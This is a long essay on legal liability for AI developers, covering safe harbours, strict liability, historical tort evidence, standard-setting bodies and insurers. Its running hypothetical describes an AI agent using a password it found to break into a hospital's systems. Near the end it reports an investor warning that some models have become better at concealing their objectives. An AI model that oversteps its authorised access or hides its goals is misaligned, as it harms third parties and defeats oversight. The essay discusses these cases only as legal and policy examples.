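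Ball has also argued that liability threatens innovation. In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed with some protection from lawsuits. Cars and prescription drugs developed largely without it, so the pattern is suggestive at most. He imagines AI systems negotiating contracts in which developers and their business customers divide the risk of each use and provide for injured outsiders. A reader replied that this misses the main question of who pays when a careless developer injures a stranger. The stranger, much like the patient in the hospital, has agreed to nothing and could have done far less than the developer to prevent the harm.

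A better argument for some protection is that liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers in their models. Testing a model for a danger creates evidence that the developer knew about it, which can help claimants prove causation and win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries about this because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. Liability can even favour riskier choices, such as letting people download a model. If criminals use a model that runs on the developer's computers, the logs may show it, but if they download the model and run it themselves, victims may never be able to prove which model they used.

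Ramakrishnan would let legislatures add extra damages when a developer that caused harm had failed to investigate it or to employ independent evaluators. Directors who had employed no such evaluators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He does not conclude that developers should have a safe harbour. A legislature could combine these penalties with a reward for testing, like the Texas clause, without taking away the victim's claim for compensation.

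### Making developers pay for everything

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois bill, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should instead apply strict liability to the most capable AI, as they do to dynamite and pet tigers. He thinks best practices are a poor test because nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. A developer could run all the standard checks, release a model whose safeguards its own engineers expected to fail, and still escape a negligence claim. Under strict liability, the company would have to decide whether the release was worth the risk, and it knows more about that than a regulator or certifier does.

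Ball fears that liability on this scale would stop useful products. Weil replies that if a product's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers can afford to pay for the harm and carry on. This reply assumes the developer receives most of the benefit. Suppose a medical model does $100 million of good, the developer earns $10 million from it, and the model also causes $20 million of harm. Strict liability would keep it off the market even though the public gains. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard partly because a jury can take the wider benefits into account.

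Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. In a more recent manuscript, Weil argued that courts consider only whether a company took particular precautions, not whether it should have gone ahead at all. Ramakrishnan answers that going ahead can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. In the case over Adam Raine's death, for example, OpenAI says that it tested its model thoroughly. Few such cases have got far, though, so developers may still claim that their models' behaviour could not have been predicted or prevented.

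Weil and Ball agree that ordinary damages do little to prevent the worst outcomes. A company can't pay more than what would bankrupt it, and Ball thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such remote disasters. Ball suggests technical standards or a shared insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's. Weil rejects a nuclear-style liability cap because it is designed to compensate victims rather than reduce risk, and because regulators know how to make reactors safe but not advanced AI systems.

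Weil would instead add punitive damages in near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If the largest award a developer could pay were $10 billion and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, such damages could in principle reflect harms of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. He concedes that if near misses prove rare, a regulator may have to approve models before release. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, which nobody can yet do reliably.

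### Small aircraft after 1994

No AI safe harbour has yet faced a serious accident, so the evidence comes from other industries in which legislatures cut liability. American makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for a collapse in sales, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. A 1994 federal law then barred most suits against the manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. It made exceptions for people who were not on board and for cases where the manufacturer had misled the aviation regulator. Cessna soon returned to the market.

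Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff to estimate that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 14% once its maker was no longer liable. Owners and pilots who could no longer expect to sue the maker seem to have become more careful. They retired old planes, made fewer night flights and filed flight plans more often.

This is good evidence that liability can make users careless, but much weaker evidence about manufacturers, because they had designed those planes at least 18 years earlier and still faced 18 years of liability for each new one. By analogy, a flower shop that could not sue the developer might watch its agent more closely. The hospital could also have protected its records better, but it had no say in how the agent worked. Under a law like the one for aircraft, the hospital would have kept its claim, as someone on the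 ground does when a plane crashes.

### Hospitals and accidental deaths

Medical malpractice tests defendants' behaviour more directly, since it is doctors and hospitals who can prevent the errors. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped damages for pain and other non-economic losses between 2003 and 2005. They counted preventable mishaps in hospitals, such as leaving an object inside a patient, and compared the trend with that in states that had not changed their law. Safety gradually worsened in the states with the new caps.

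*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used a different national sample of hospital records and found no such decline after damage caps. It found signs that care improved where states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. If that is right, changing what the law requires may do more for safety than changing how much a careless defendant pays, which fits the last row of the table. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber studied military hospitals, which active-duty patients cannot sue. Treating those patients cost about 5% less, with no measurable harm to their health. But military doctors still answer to superiors and inspectors.

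Some evidence suggests that limiting lawsuits saves lives. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding road accidents, from 1981 to 2000 and associated the period's tort reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Their explanation is that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, and that people who expected less compensation took more care.

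Laws that let courts subtract a victim's insurance payments from an award, however, were associated with more deaths. States also choose when to limit lawsuits, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected accidents. Caps on non-economic damages look helpful in this study but harmful in Zabinski and Black's. Both findings could be right, because this study covered accidental deaths of many kinds, while Zabinski and Black measured errors inside hospitals. The hospital study seems closer to the case of AI, because developers, like hospitals, control most of the precautions. Cheaper AI would save lives only if people used it for things like better medical care.

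### Liability and new medical devices

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a rise in liability rather than a cut. Jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, failed in many patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patents for new implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had only provided raw materials that met the agreed specifications.

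Like DuPont, an AI developer supplies a component that other companies build into products, and a court might make it pay for one of their mistakes. It could respond by refusing to serve hospitals. But DuPont could leave the implant market easily because it earned almost nothing there, and it had little control over how implants were designed. A developer earns a good deal from businesses that build on its model and can change how the model behaves, so it is less likely to leave and better able to prevent harm.

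Liability can also encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that patents for medical devices fell in states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Doctors who worry less about being sued may be less willing to pay for safer equipment. If the same holds for AI, protecting hospitals or banks from liability when they use AI agents could shrink the market for safer agents.

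### Vaccines after 1986

The vaccine industry got both protection from liability and a fund for the injured. In the early 1980s, parents began to sue over a whooping cough vaccine that they believed had caused brain damage. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), such suits rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers of the vaccine left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

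Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A family must first bring its claim to a special federal programme, which pays without proof that anyone was careless. An official table lists known injuries for each vaccine and how soon each must appear. If an injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme pays for care and lost earnings but limits compensation for pain, and for a death, to $250,000. It usually pays the family's lawyer even if the claim fails, so a family with a weak claim can still get legal help. A tax on each dose funds the programme, at 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion.

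A family that dislikes the result can still sue, but the Supreme Court ruled six to two in Bruesewitz's case that families cannot claim the vaccine's design was defective. Even so, vaccines did not become visibly more dangerous. In the 1990s a new whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one. In 1999 the maker of a vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection, withdrew it about a year after launch, when doctors reported cases of blocked bowels.

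Crediting the shield for this would be a mistake, because the Food and Drug Administration has to license every vaccine, and the 1986 Act also made doctors report serious reactions, which is how the rotavirus problem came to light. No comparable group of vaccines stayed outside the Act, so nobody can tell how safe vaccines would have been with more lawsuits. The experience suggests a shield need not reduce safety when a regulator checks each product and someone tracks the injuries, but developers of general-purpose AI have no such regulator in the United States.

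A liability shield also does not guarantee generous compensation. COVID vaccines came under a separate 2005 law, which blocks nearly all lawsuits and sends injured people to a different programme. That programme has a one-year filing deadline and pays nothing for pain or lawyers' fees. By 2025 it had received more than 10,000 COVID claims and paid only a few dozen.

A fund for AI injuries could pay the hospital's patient without a long fight over whether the developer was careless. But an official table works for vaccines because each one has a short list of known side effects, whereas a general-purpose agent can do harm in ways nobody has listed. The vaccine tax is also the same for safer and more dangerous products. To give developers a reason to be careful, an AI fund would have to charge them more if their models caused more harm.

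## Who writes the standards by which courts judge care?

Without a compensation fund, a person injured by AI usually has to prove negligence. Because courts consider industry practice, developers help set the standard of care just by the way they work. They also publish safety frameworks, advise the bodies that draft standards, and pay for research that judges may read.

### Two tugs without a working radio

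In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were each towing three coal barges to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The US Weather Bureau had broadcast two forecasts the day before. The master of another tug had heard the first or something like it and sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three more tows had followed him. The masters of the Montrose and the Hooper had their own radios on board, but neither worked. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one company on that coast did.

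The owner could therefore argue that it had done what was normal in its trade. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, rejected that argument. Learned Hand, who later wrote the formula comparing a precaution's cost with the expected loss, accepted that common practice is usually reasonable. But a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts must have the last word. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the Montrose's master testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like the second one. The court held the tugs liable. (It also blamed the barges, whose pumps had failed.)

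Lawyers cite *The T.J. Hooper* for the rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter. The decision was easier than the rule suggests, because there was no firm custom. Judge Learned Hand pointed out that some tugs had radios and some did not, so the court could say that the more careful owners were right.

The hospital in the flower-shop example would likewise look for a developer whose agent asks before using a password it finds. If one exists, its rivals are in the tug owner's position. Otherwise, the defendant can point to common practice, which may well persuade a jury. The hospital could still win by showing that a safeguard costing $1 million would have prevented $2 million of expected loss. Courts have traditionally let customary medical practice define reasonable care for doctors, but AI developers don't have that protection.

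A developer that adopts a new precaution makes its competitors easier to sue. In theory, competitors could reduce that risk by agreeing on a modest common standard, though there is no evidence that AI developers have done so.

### A company's own promises

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every agent for unauthorised use of passwords before release. If the company ran the test and found nothing, it can show the jury that it was careful. If it skipped the test, the hospital can argue that the company itself thought the test necessary and affordable. Judges generally let juries consider a company's breach of its own rules, but don't treat those rules as the legal standard. Otherwise, a company that promised more than the law required would be worse off than one that promised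 nothing.

A developer's failure to follow its own framework could be stronger evidence of negligence where a statute requires it to do so. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. It is unsettled whether the new state laws will have this effect. If they do, each developer will have written part of the rule that can make it liable, which gives it a good reason to promise "appropriate testing" instead of a particular test.

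California's law limits this freedom a little by requiring developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This gives more influence to the bodies that write those documents.

### The American Law Institute's AI project

The American Law Institute, whose 1965 Restatement exempted "good tobacco", approved a project on AI in October 2024. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, so it should help the hospital's patient more than the hospital, which mainly lost income. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project will produce Principles rather than a Restatement because there were too few AI cases to restate. Principles are recommendations, and the Institute can address them to courts in a new area of law.

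Two law professors, Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, write the drafts and are known as Reporters. In an interview summarised in Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), Geistfeld said the aim was to work out what existing law, "properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The interview also covered testing, monitoring and the growing importance of industry best practices. Ramakrishnan favours negligence over strict liability.

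The project is still at an early stage. American Law Institute members voted on several other drafts in May 2026 but not this one, and the Institute scheduled a meeting on a Preliminary Draft for October 30. Nothing becomes the Institute's position until both its Council and members approve it. Until a draft reaches the full membership, only the Council and the project's participants can read it, according to the Institute's *Project Life Cycle*. Yet Ballard Spahr reports that preliminary drafts are already shaping legal and academic discussion.

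Lawyers who work for AI developers are among the 49 Advisers who review and comment on drafts of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Six Advisers work for AI developers: two each at Anthropic and Google, including its DeepMind laboratory, and one each at OpenAI and xAI. Apple and Salesforce have one each. Andy Song, one of the Google Advisers, also gave an introduction to AI at the 2025 annual meeting of the Institute, whose members will eventually vote on the project.

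The other Advisers include many professors, lawyers who represent claimants, and eight current or retired judges. They include Justin Nelson, who helped lead the authors' copyright suit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge who held in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that social media platforms are services. A larger consultative group, open to any member of the Institute, includes lawyers from Google, Amazon and firms that sue manufacturers.

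Advisers can't insist on changes. In a letter to the Institute, the leaders of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026) complained that the Reporters of its copyright Restatement had "virtually unlimited discretion" over the text they sent to the Council. More than a third of that project's participants had resigned just before the final vote. If the AI project works the same way, persuading Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan will matter far more than holding six of the 49 seats.

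The American Law Institute's conflict rules are therefore strictest for Reporters. Its *Policy Statement and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest* (2020) requires a Reporter to tell the director in writing about outside work that might cause a conflict. Anyone can ask to see the disclosures, though the Institute may redact them. The Institute doesn't ban such work, because it pays Reporters too little to justify a ban. The policy covers paid engagements and family connections, so a Reporter who met an industry committee privately, as William Prosser met the tobacco lawyers in 1961, would apparently not have to disclose the meeting unless he was also working for the industry.

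Advisers have lighter duties. They must say so if they know that a decision could materially benefit a client, but they need not name the client. OpenAI's employee is listed with his employer, so readers can see the connection. A law firm's name is less informative, because a partner may have several AI companies as clients. The American Law Institute's *Council Rule 4.03* (2024) forbids members to represent clients in its proceedings, and members who do so can be expelled.

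The Institute has traditionally relied on income from legal publishing, which is changing partly because of AI. It has also raised $32 million in a fundraising campaign, according to its *ALI Reporter* (2026). No AI developer is known to be paying for the liability project. Business groups do not regard the Institute as an ally either. In *American Law Institute*, the American Tort Reform Association accuses it of "proposing novel liability expansion".

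### Government scientists, a trade body and auditors

The Institute's text will describe legal duties in general terms. Other bodies write the more technical guidance, such as how to test a model before release.

| Body | Who runs it | Who pays | How developers take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Law Institute | Its Council and members | Publishing income and donations | Six of the 49 Advisers on the AI project |
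| NIST and its AI centre | US Commerce Department | Mainly Congress | Comment on drafts and volunteer models for testing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Its member companies | Govern it and contribute staff and research |
| Auditors under the Illinois law | Private firms | Probably the developer they audit | Hire the auditor and supply the records |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, with contributions from more than 240 organisations. Texas names NIST's guidance in the clause protecting companies that find their own violations. The framework tells companies to identify, measure and manage their risks but does not say how much risk is acceptable. A court could use it to conclude that the flower shop's developer should have considered stolen passwords, but not to decide whether the developer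 should have spent $1 million on a check.

NIST's AI centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models before release, so its access depended on their cooperation.

Developers have much more control over the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes reports on safety frameworks and testing, and a court looking for the industry's "consensus" would naturally consult them. Only companies that build the most capable models can join, so hospitals, insurers and injured people have no vote. Developers could therefore keep the standard low, but that doesn't show that they have. The forum's guidance may also push its more careless members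 to do better.

Auditors could provide a check on this, but the AI auditing profession barely exists, and the audits that Illinois requires have not begun. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy, as accountants do. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass.

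### Exxon's professors

Companies can also influence what judges read about the law itself. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay about $5 billion in punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon hired at least nine academics, who published 13 papers, according to Grist's *Academics Up in Arms Over Exxon-Funded Research*. The company cited articles critical of punitive damages in its appeal without mentioning that it had paid for them.

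*Seeding Science, Courting Conclusions* (Freudenburg, 2005) describes how such an approach worked. A company representative phoned Freudenburg, a sociologist, to ask whether he would write an article that the company could cite in its appeal. Freudenburg does not name the company, but other accounts identify it as Exxon. The caller didn't expect scholarship to sway jurors, but thought that judges' clerks would often read it. The lawyers could first tell the court that a professor had submitted the article to a journal, and later that the journal had accepted it.

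Nobody pressed Freudenburg to change his views. He suggested only topics he was comfortable with and let the company choose which to support. He came to think that the company's most effective technique was to encourage researchers to see themselves as independent.

A company can therefore skew a body of research even if every researcher is honest, much as it can skew the precedent set by honest judges by choosing which cases to settle. Suppose 20 professors study punitive damages and half of them conclude that juries are unpredictable. If each writes one paper, the literature is evenly split. If a company pays the ten whose views it likes to write two more papers each, the split becomes 30 to 10. A review of 1,140 medical studies, cited by Freudenburg, found a clear association between industry funding and conclusions that favoured industry.

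The Exxon case reached the Supreme Court in 2008, after an appeals court had halved the punitive award to $2.5 billion. Justice Souter's opinion cited several mock-jury experiments but declined in a footnote to rely on them because Exxon had partly funded the research. The Court still called punitive awards unpredictable and cut the award against Exxon to $507 million. Some critics thought it had adopted the studies' approach anyway, according to the ABA Journal's *Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*.

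Nobody can show that the papers changed the result, because the justices had other reasons for wanting limits. The funding could still have been a good investment. Even at $1 million for each of the nine academics, a very generous guess, Exxon's spending would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of the final $2 billion reduction by half a percentage point.

Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, accept that money can influence conclusions but think the Court was wrong to ignore studies because of their disclosed funding. Most law journals had no conflict-of-interest policy, so judges could not know who had paid for the other work they cited. The same opinion relied on a study with four co-authors from a research centre that the ExxonMobil Foundation had supported for at least 20 years. Ignoring only studies with disclosed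 funding also rewards researchers who don't disclose theirs. Epstein and Clarke think judges should examine a study's methods instead.

Their objection is even stronger for AI safety research, much of which developers produce or fund. A court that ignored all of it would lose some of the best evidence about which dangers a company knew of and which precautions worked. That could hurt the hospital as much as the developer. No AI company is known to have commissioned law articles to cite in its own appeal, as Exxon did.

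### Standards written without the developers

Keeping developers out of the drafting would also have drawbacks. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to know much less about frontier models than the companies do, and a committee of law professors would have the same problem. Such a committee might require an agent to refuse any task that mentions a password. That rule would stop the flower shop's agent from logging in to the shop's own accounts, and it would not have prevented the break-in, because the employee's instruction mentioned only flowers. Engineers who have watched many agents misbehave would know to put the check at the point where the agent tries to use the password.

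Hand also needed expert knowledge from inside the industry. The masters who had taken shelter that day showed him what a prudent tug master would have done, and he valued them as "impartial experts" because they had made their choice before anyone sued. Comparable witnesses will be harder to find for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models, and each can expect to be sued over the same precautions as the defendant.

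## What limits the developers' influence?

Like AI developers, some claimants' lawyers, state governments and insurers expect to face the same liability questions again. Businesses that deploy AI would also often prefer the developer to pay when the AI goes wrong.

### Lawyers who keep coming back

Lawyers for bereaved families may sue AI companies many times, even though each family may sue only once. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a non-profit that helped bring the first suits against Character.AI, announced three more against OpenAI. It filed one with the Social Media Victims Law Center over the death of a 15-year-old, and the other two with McKool Smith, a commercial trial firm, for people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. It expects all three to join the coordinated cases in San Francisco.

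Coordination lets these lawyers share costs. Suppose it takes $3 million to obtain and analyse OpenAI's records and hire experts. Few lawyers would spend that on one $5 million claim, because a typical one-third fee would bring in only about $1.7 million if they won. Dividing the cost among 33 cases brings it to about $91,000 per case. The claimants then get much of the saving that Karnow described for a company late in a series of similar suits.

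Federal courts do this on a larger scale through multidistrict litigation, which sends similar suits from around the country to one judge until they are ready for trial. The judge picks a few lawyers to lead the claimants' side. *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2017) studied 73 of these proceedings, which covered about 312,500 suits over products and sales practices. Lawyers with more than one lead role held 63% of the claimants' lead positions, and 50 people held 30%. Firms with more than one role held 78% of the positions on the claimants' side and 82% on the defence side. By that measure, the two sides' law firms were about equally experienced in this kind of litigation, even though nearly all the claimants were new to it.

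Rave and Bradt (2019) welcome this in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side*, arguing that multidistrict litigation lets claimants' lawyers pursue favorable legal rules more effectively than class actions or individual suits do.

Burch and Williams are more worried because the lead lawyers control the negotiations and want high fees, while the defendant wants every case to end. All 13 settlements they examined had at least one term that helped the defendant close the litigation, and nearly all had a term that increased the lead lawyers' fees. Merck's Vioxx settlement promoted closure by letting the company withdraw unless 85% of eligible claimants accepted and by requiring participating lawyers to recommend the deal to all their eligible clients.

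Suppose a developer can settle a group of cases for $300 million, of which the lead lawyers get $15 million, or for $280 million, of which they get $20 million. The second deal saves the developer $20 million and pays the lead lawyers $5 million more, but it leaves the claimants with $25 million less. Burch and Williams could not show that claimants had actually done worse, because they had too few other settlements to compare. The terms were also public in only ten of the 34 proceedings that Burch (2020) counted as ending in private settlements.

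Experienced lawyers may also help their clients more than they shape the law. Of the suits that courts had sent to multidistrict proceedings by the end of 2013, only 2.9% had gone back to their original courts for trial. The judge in charge issues some important rulings along the way. But a settlement that ends every case at once also removes the chance of an appeal, so these lawyers probably do more to raise the price of settling than to produce binding precedents.

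### States that never accepted the terms

State attorneys general don't need a user's permission to sue, and a user's arbitration clause doesn't bind them. In 2002 the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue Waffle House on behalf of an employee who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had not. The same reasoning should apply to states. An attorney general can also demand documents before filing a suit, which an injured person usually can't, and can insist on a public settlement. Character Technologies could keep the terms of its settlement with Megan Garcia secret, but would find that much harder with a state.

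Attorneys general also lobby Congress. In May 2025, 40 of them, from both parties, wrote to oppose the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the Senate dropped it less than two months later. Governors and child-safety groups opposed it too, so the letter may not have been decisive.

States have their own interests, however. They usually keep the penalties they collect, and a large joint settlement lets an attorney general announce a success without risking a trial. Such a settlement would set no precedent for the hospital in the flower-shop example.

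The federal government could be a further check. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that in September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" by themselves. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct the agents. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw, which is roughly the flower shop's position.

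### Businesses that would rather the developer paid

When a jury puts more of the fault on the developer, the deployer usually pays less, so deployers have a reason to want developers held liable. Since 2019, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has held that developers of autonomous AI for diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for the system's failures and carry insurance. The RISE Act would do nearly the opposite by giving developers immunity when a doctor relies on their product.

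General business associations have been less helpful to injured people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members presumably buy AI rather than build it, backed Tesla's appeal in the Benavides case. This makes sense if deployers mainly want to pay less. In the earlier example, the flower shop owes $2 million of the patient's $10 million loss. It saves that $2 million whether the law moves its share to the developer or blocks the patient's claim altogether. Blocking the claim also avoids a fight with its supplier.

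Large customers can protect themselves by contract instead. Anthropic's filing for its planned share offering discloses uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A bank might have the bargaining power to get such a promise for every kind of loss, though its contract would not protect anyone else. A flower shop is unlikely to have that power.

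### Insurers who would rather not cover it

Insurers can end up on the claimants' side. If the hospital has cover for computer failures, its insurer can pay for the lost income and can then normally take over the hospital's claim and sue the developer. The insurer would have many other policyholders whom AI agents might harm, so it would care about the legal rule the case might set as well as the money it could recover.

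Insurers can also make the companies they cover more careful by charging them more or refusing cover if they skip precautions. But many are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several types of policy, which would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use or development of AI.

In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced three exclusions for general liability policies, the basic cover that a small business might buy. The exclusions apply to any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for wrongs such as defamation. By July more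 insurers were asking state regulators to let them use these exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026).

The forms are optional, and Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber or professional liability insurance, may still cover some AI losses. EconoFact reports that insurers lack records of past losses and fear extremely large AI claims. It adds that exclusions may be hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI was involved.

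These exclusions affect deployers first, but they can increase what a developer pays. If the flower shop's policy excludes its $2 million share and the shop goes bankrupt, the patient could collect that share from the developer in a state with joint and several liability. A shop that knows it isn't covered also has more reason to ask the developer for an indemnity, or to use a safer agent.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance could make AI developers safer. Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. Insurers have also sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or rewarded paperwork instead of safety. Trout still sees a lot of potential for insurance in AI, because developers are racing each other, tend to be overconfident and might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. He expects insurance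 to help most with disasters that hurt outsiders, because companies already lose sales when their products hurt buyers.

He doubts this will happen without legislation. His preferred law would require the few leading developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, on terms that encouraged a single specialist insurer to form, ideally one the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because it would then be insuring itself. Under joint ownership, each developer would pay part of the others' losses and so would want them to be careful.

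That gives developers a reason to police each other, which they mostly lack now. But the insurer would also be another body that developers control, and it could save money by lobbying for limits on liability. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund the article.)

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe what could go wrong. Anthropic's October 2026 filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to these risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in its rival SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

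Many of the risks Anthropic described to investors concern liability. It said the law has not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and that it is unclear when those actions legally bind the business that deployed the agent. It also warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate", according to a Free Press Journal report on a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. Those caps limit what a business customer can recover to a year's fees, so Anthropic may be much more exposed than its terms suggest.

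Insurance may not cover all of a developer's liability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not cover a catastrophic incident. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the S-1 disclosed an investigative demand from the FTC.

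Companies have good reason to list even remote risks, because shareholders can sue over a serious one left out. The filing is therefore better evidence of which claims Anthropic's lawyers consider possible than of how likely those claims are. The filing could still help a claimant. Anthropic told investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", so it would struggle to persuade a jury that a break-in by its agent was unforeseeable.

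Going public would make large lawsuits harder to hide, but the effect is limited. One disclosure rule lets a listed company leave out damages claims worth less than 10% of its current assets. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Under that rule, it might be able to omit a $10 billion claim, though other rules could still require it to report a likely loss. It could easily settle a single $5 million claim without disclosing it.

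Anthropic's legal form is a weaker constraint than it seems. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, so an injured patient can't use it to sue.

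### Voters and jurors

Developers also have to persuade the public, which elects legislators and serves on juries. Poll results on AI liability depend heavily on who asks and how. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter regulation, found that 70% of Californians it polled supported SB 1047, the bill that would have let the state sue developers for damages, and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber told people that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and might make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have affected few small startups.

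The first poll's result is probably closer to what people think, but neither poll asked only about liability. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Public opinion may matter more when a proposal is easy to understand. An outright shield for mass-casualty harms, like the one in the Illinois bill that OpenAI initially supported, is much easier to attack than a preemption clause in a long federal bill.

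### When nobody can push back

These opponents are weakest when a developer does a little harm to many people. If a faulty model costs a million people $30 each, few lawyers would take one person's claim, and a class-action waiver may rule out a joint suit, as it did for AT&T's customers. The loss would also be too small for most people to claim on their insurance. An attorney general could sue on everyone's behalf, but would first have to notice the pattern.

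Secrecy weakens all of these limits on developers' influence, because lawyers need evidence, insurers need a record of losses, and an attorney general needs a reason to investigate. In some cases, even the developer may not have this information. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose visibility into its own operations as its models do more of the company's work, and that some models have become better at concealing their objectives.

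A federal statute could stop several of the developers' opponents at once. If it barred state-law claims over how developers design and test their models, specialist lawyers would have few cases left, and attorneys general could lose many of theirs. Liability insurers would have little reason to check a developer's precautions. Deployers might support the statute if it protected them too. States would have their best chance to resist before Congress voted, as they did in 2025.

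Finally, the developer may be unable to pay. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover almost any ordinary claim, but not a disaster as expensive as Fukushima, which cost about $190 billion. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers could compete with injured people for what remained. Many smaller developers would run out of money much sooner. Victims might then have to rely on the government, and Trout warns that a company that expects a public rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster.
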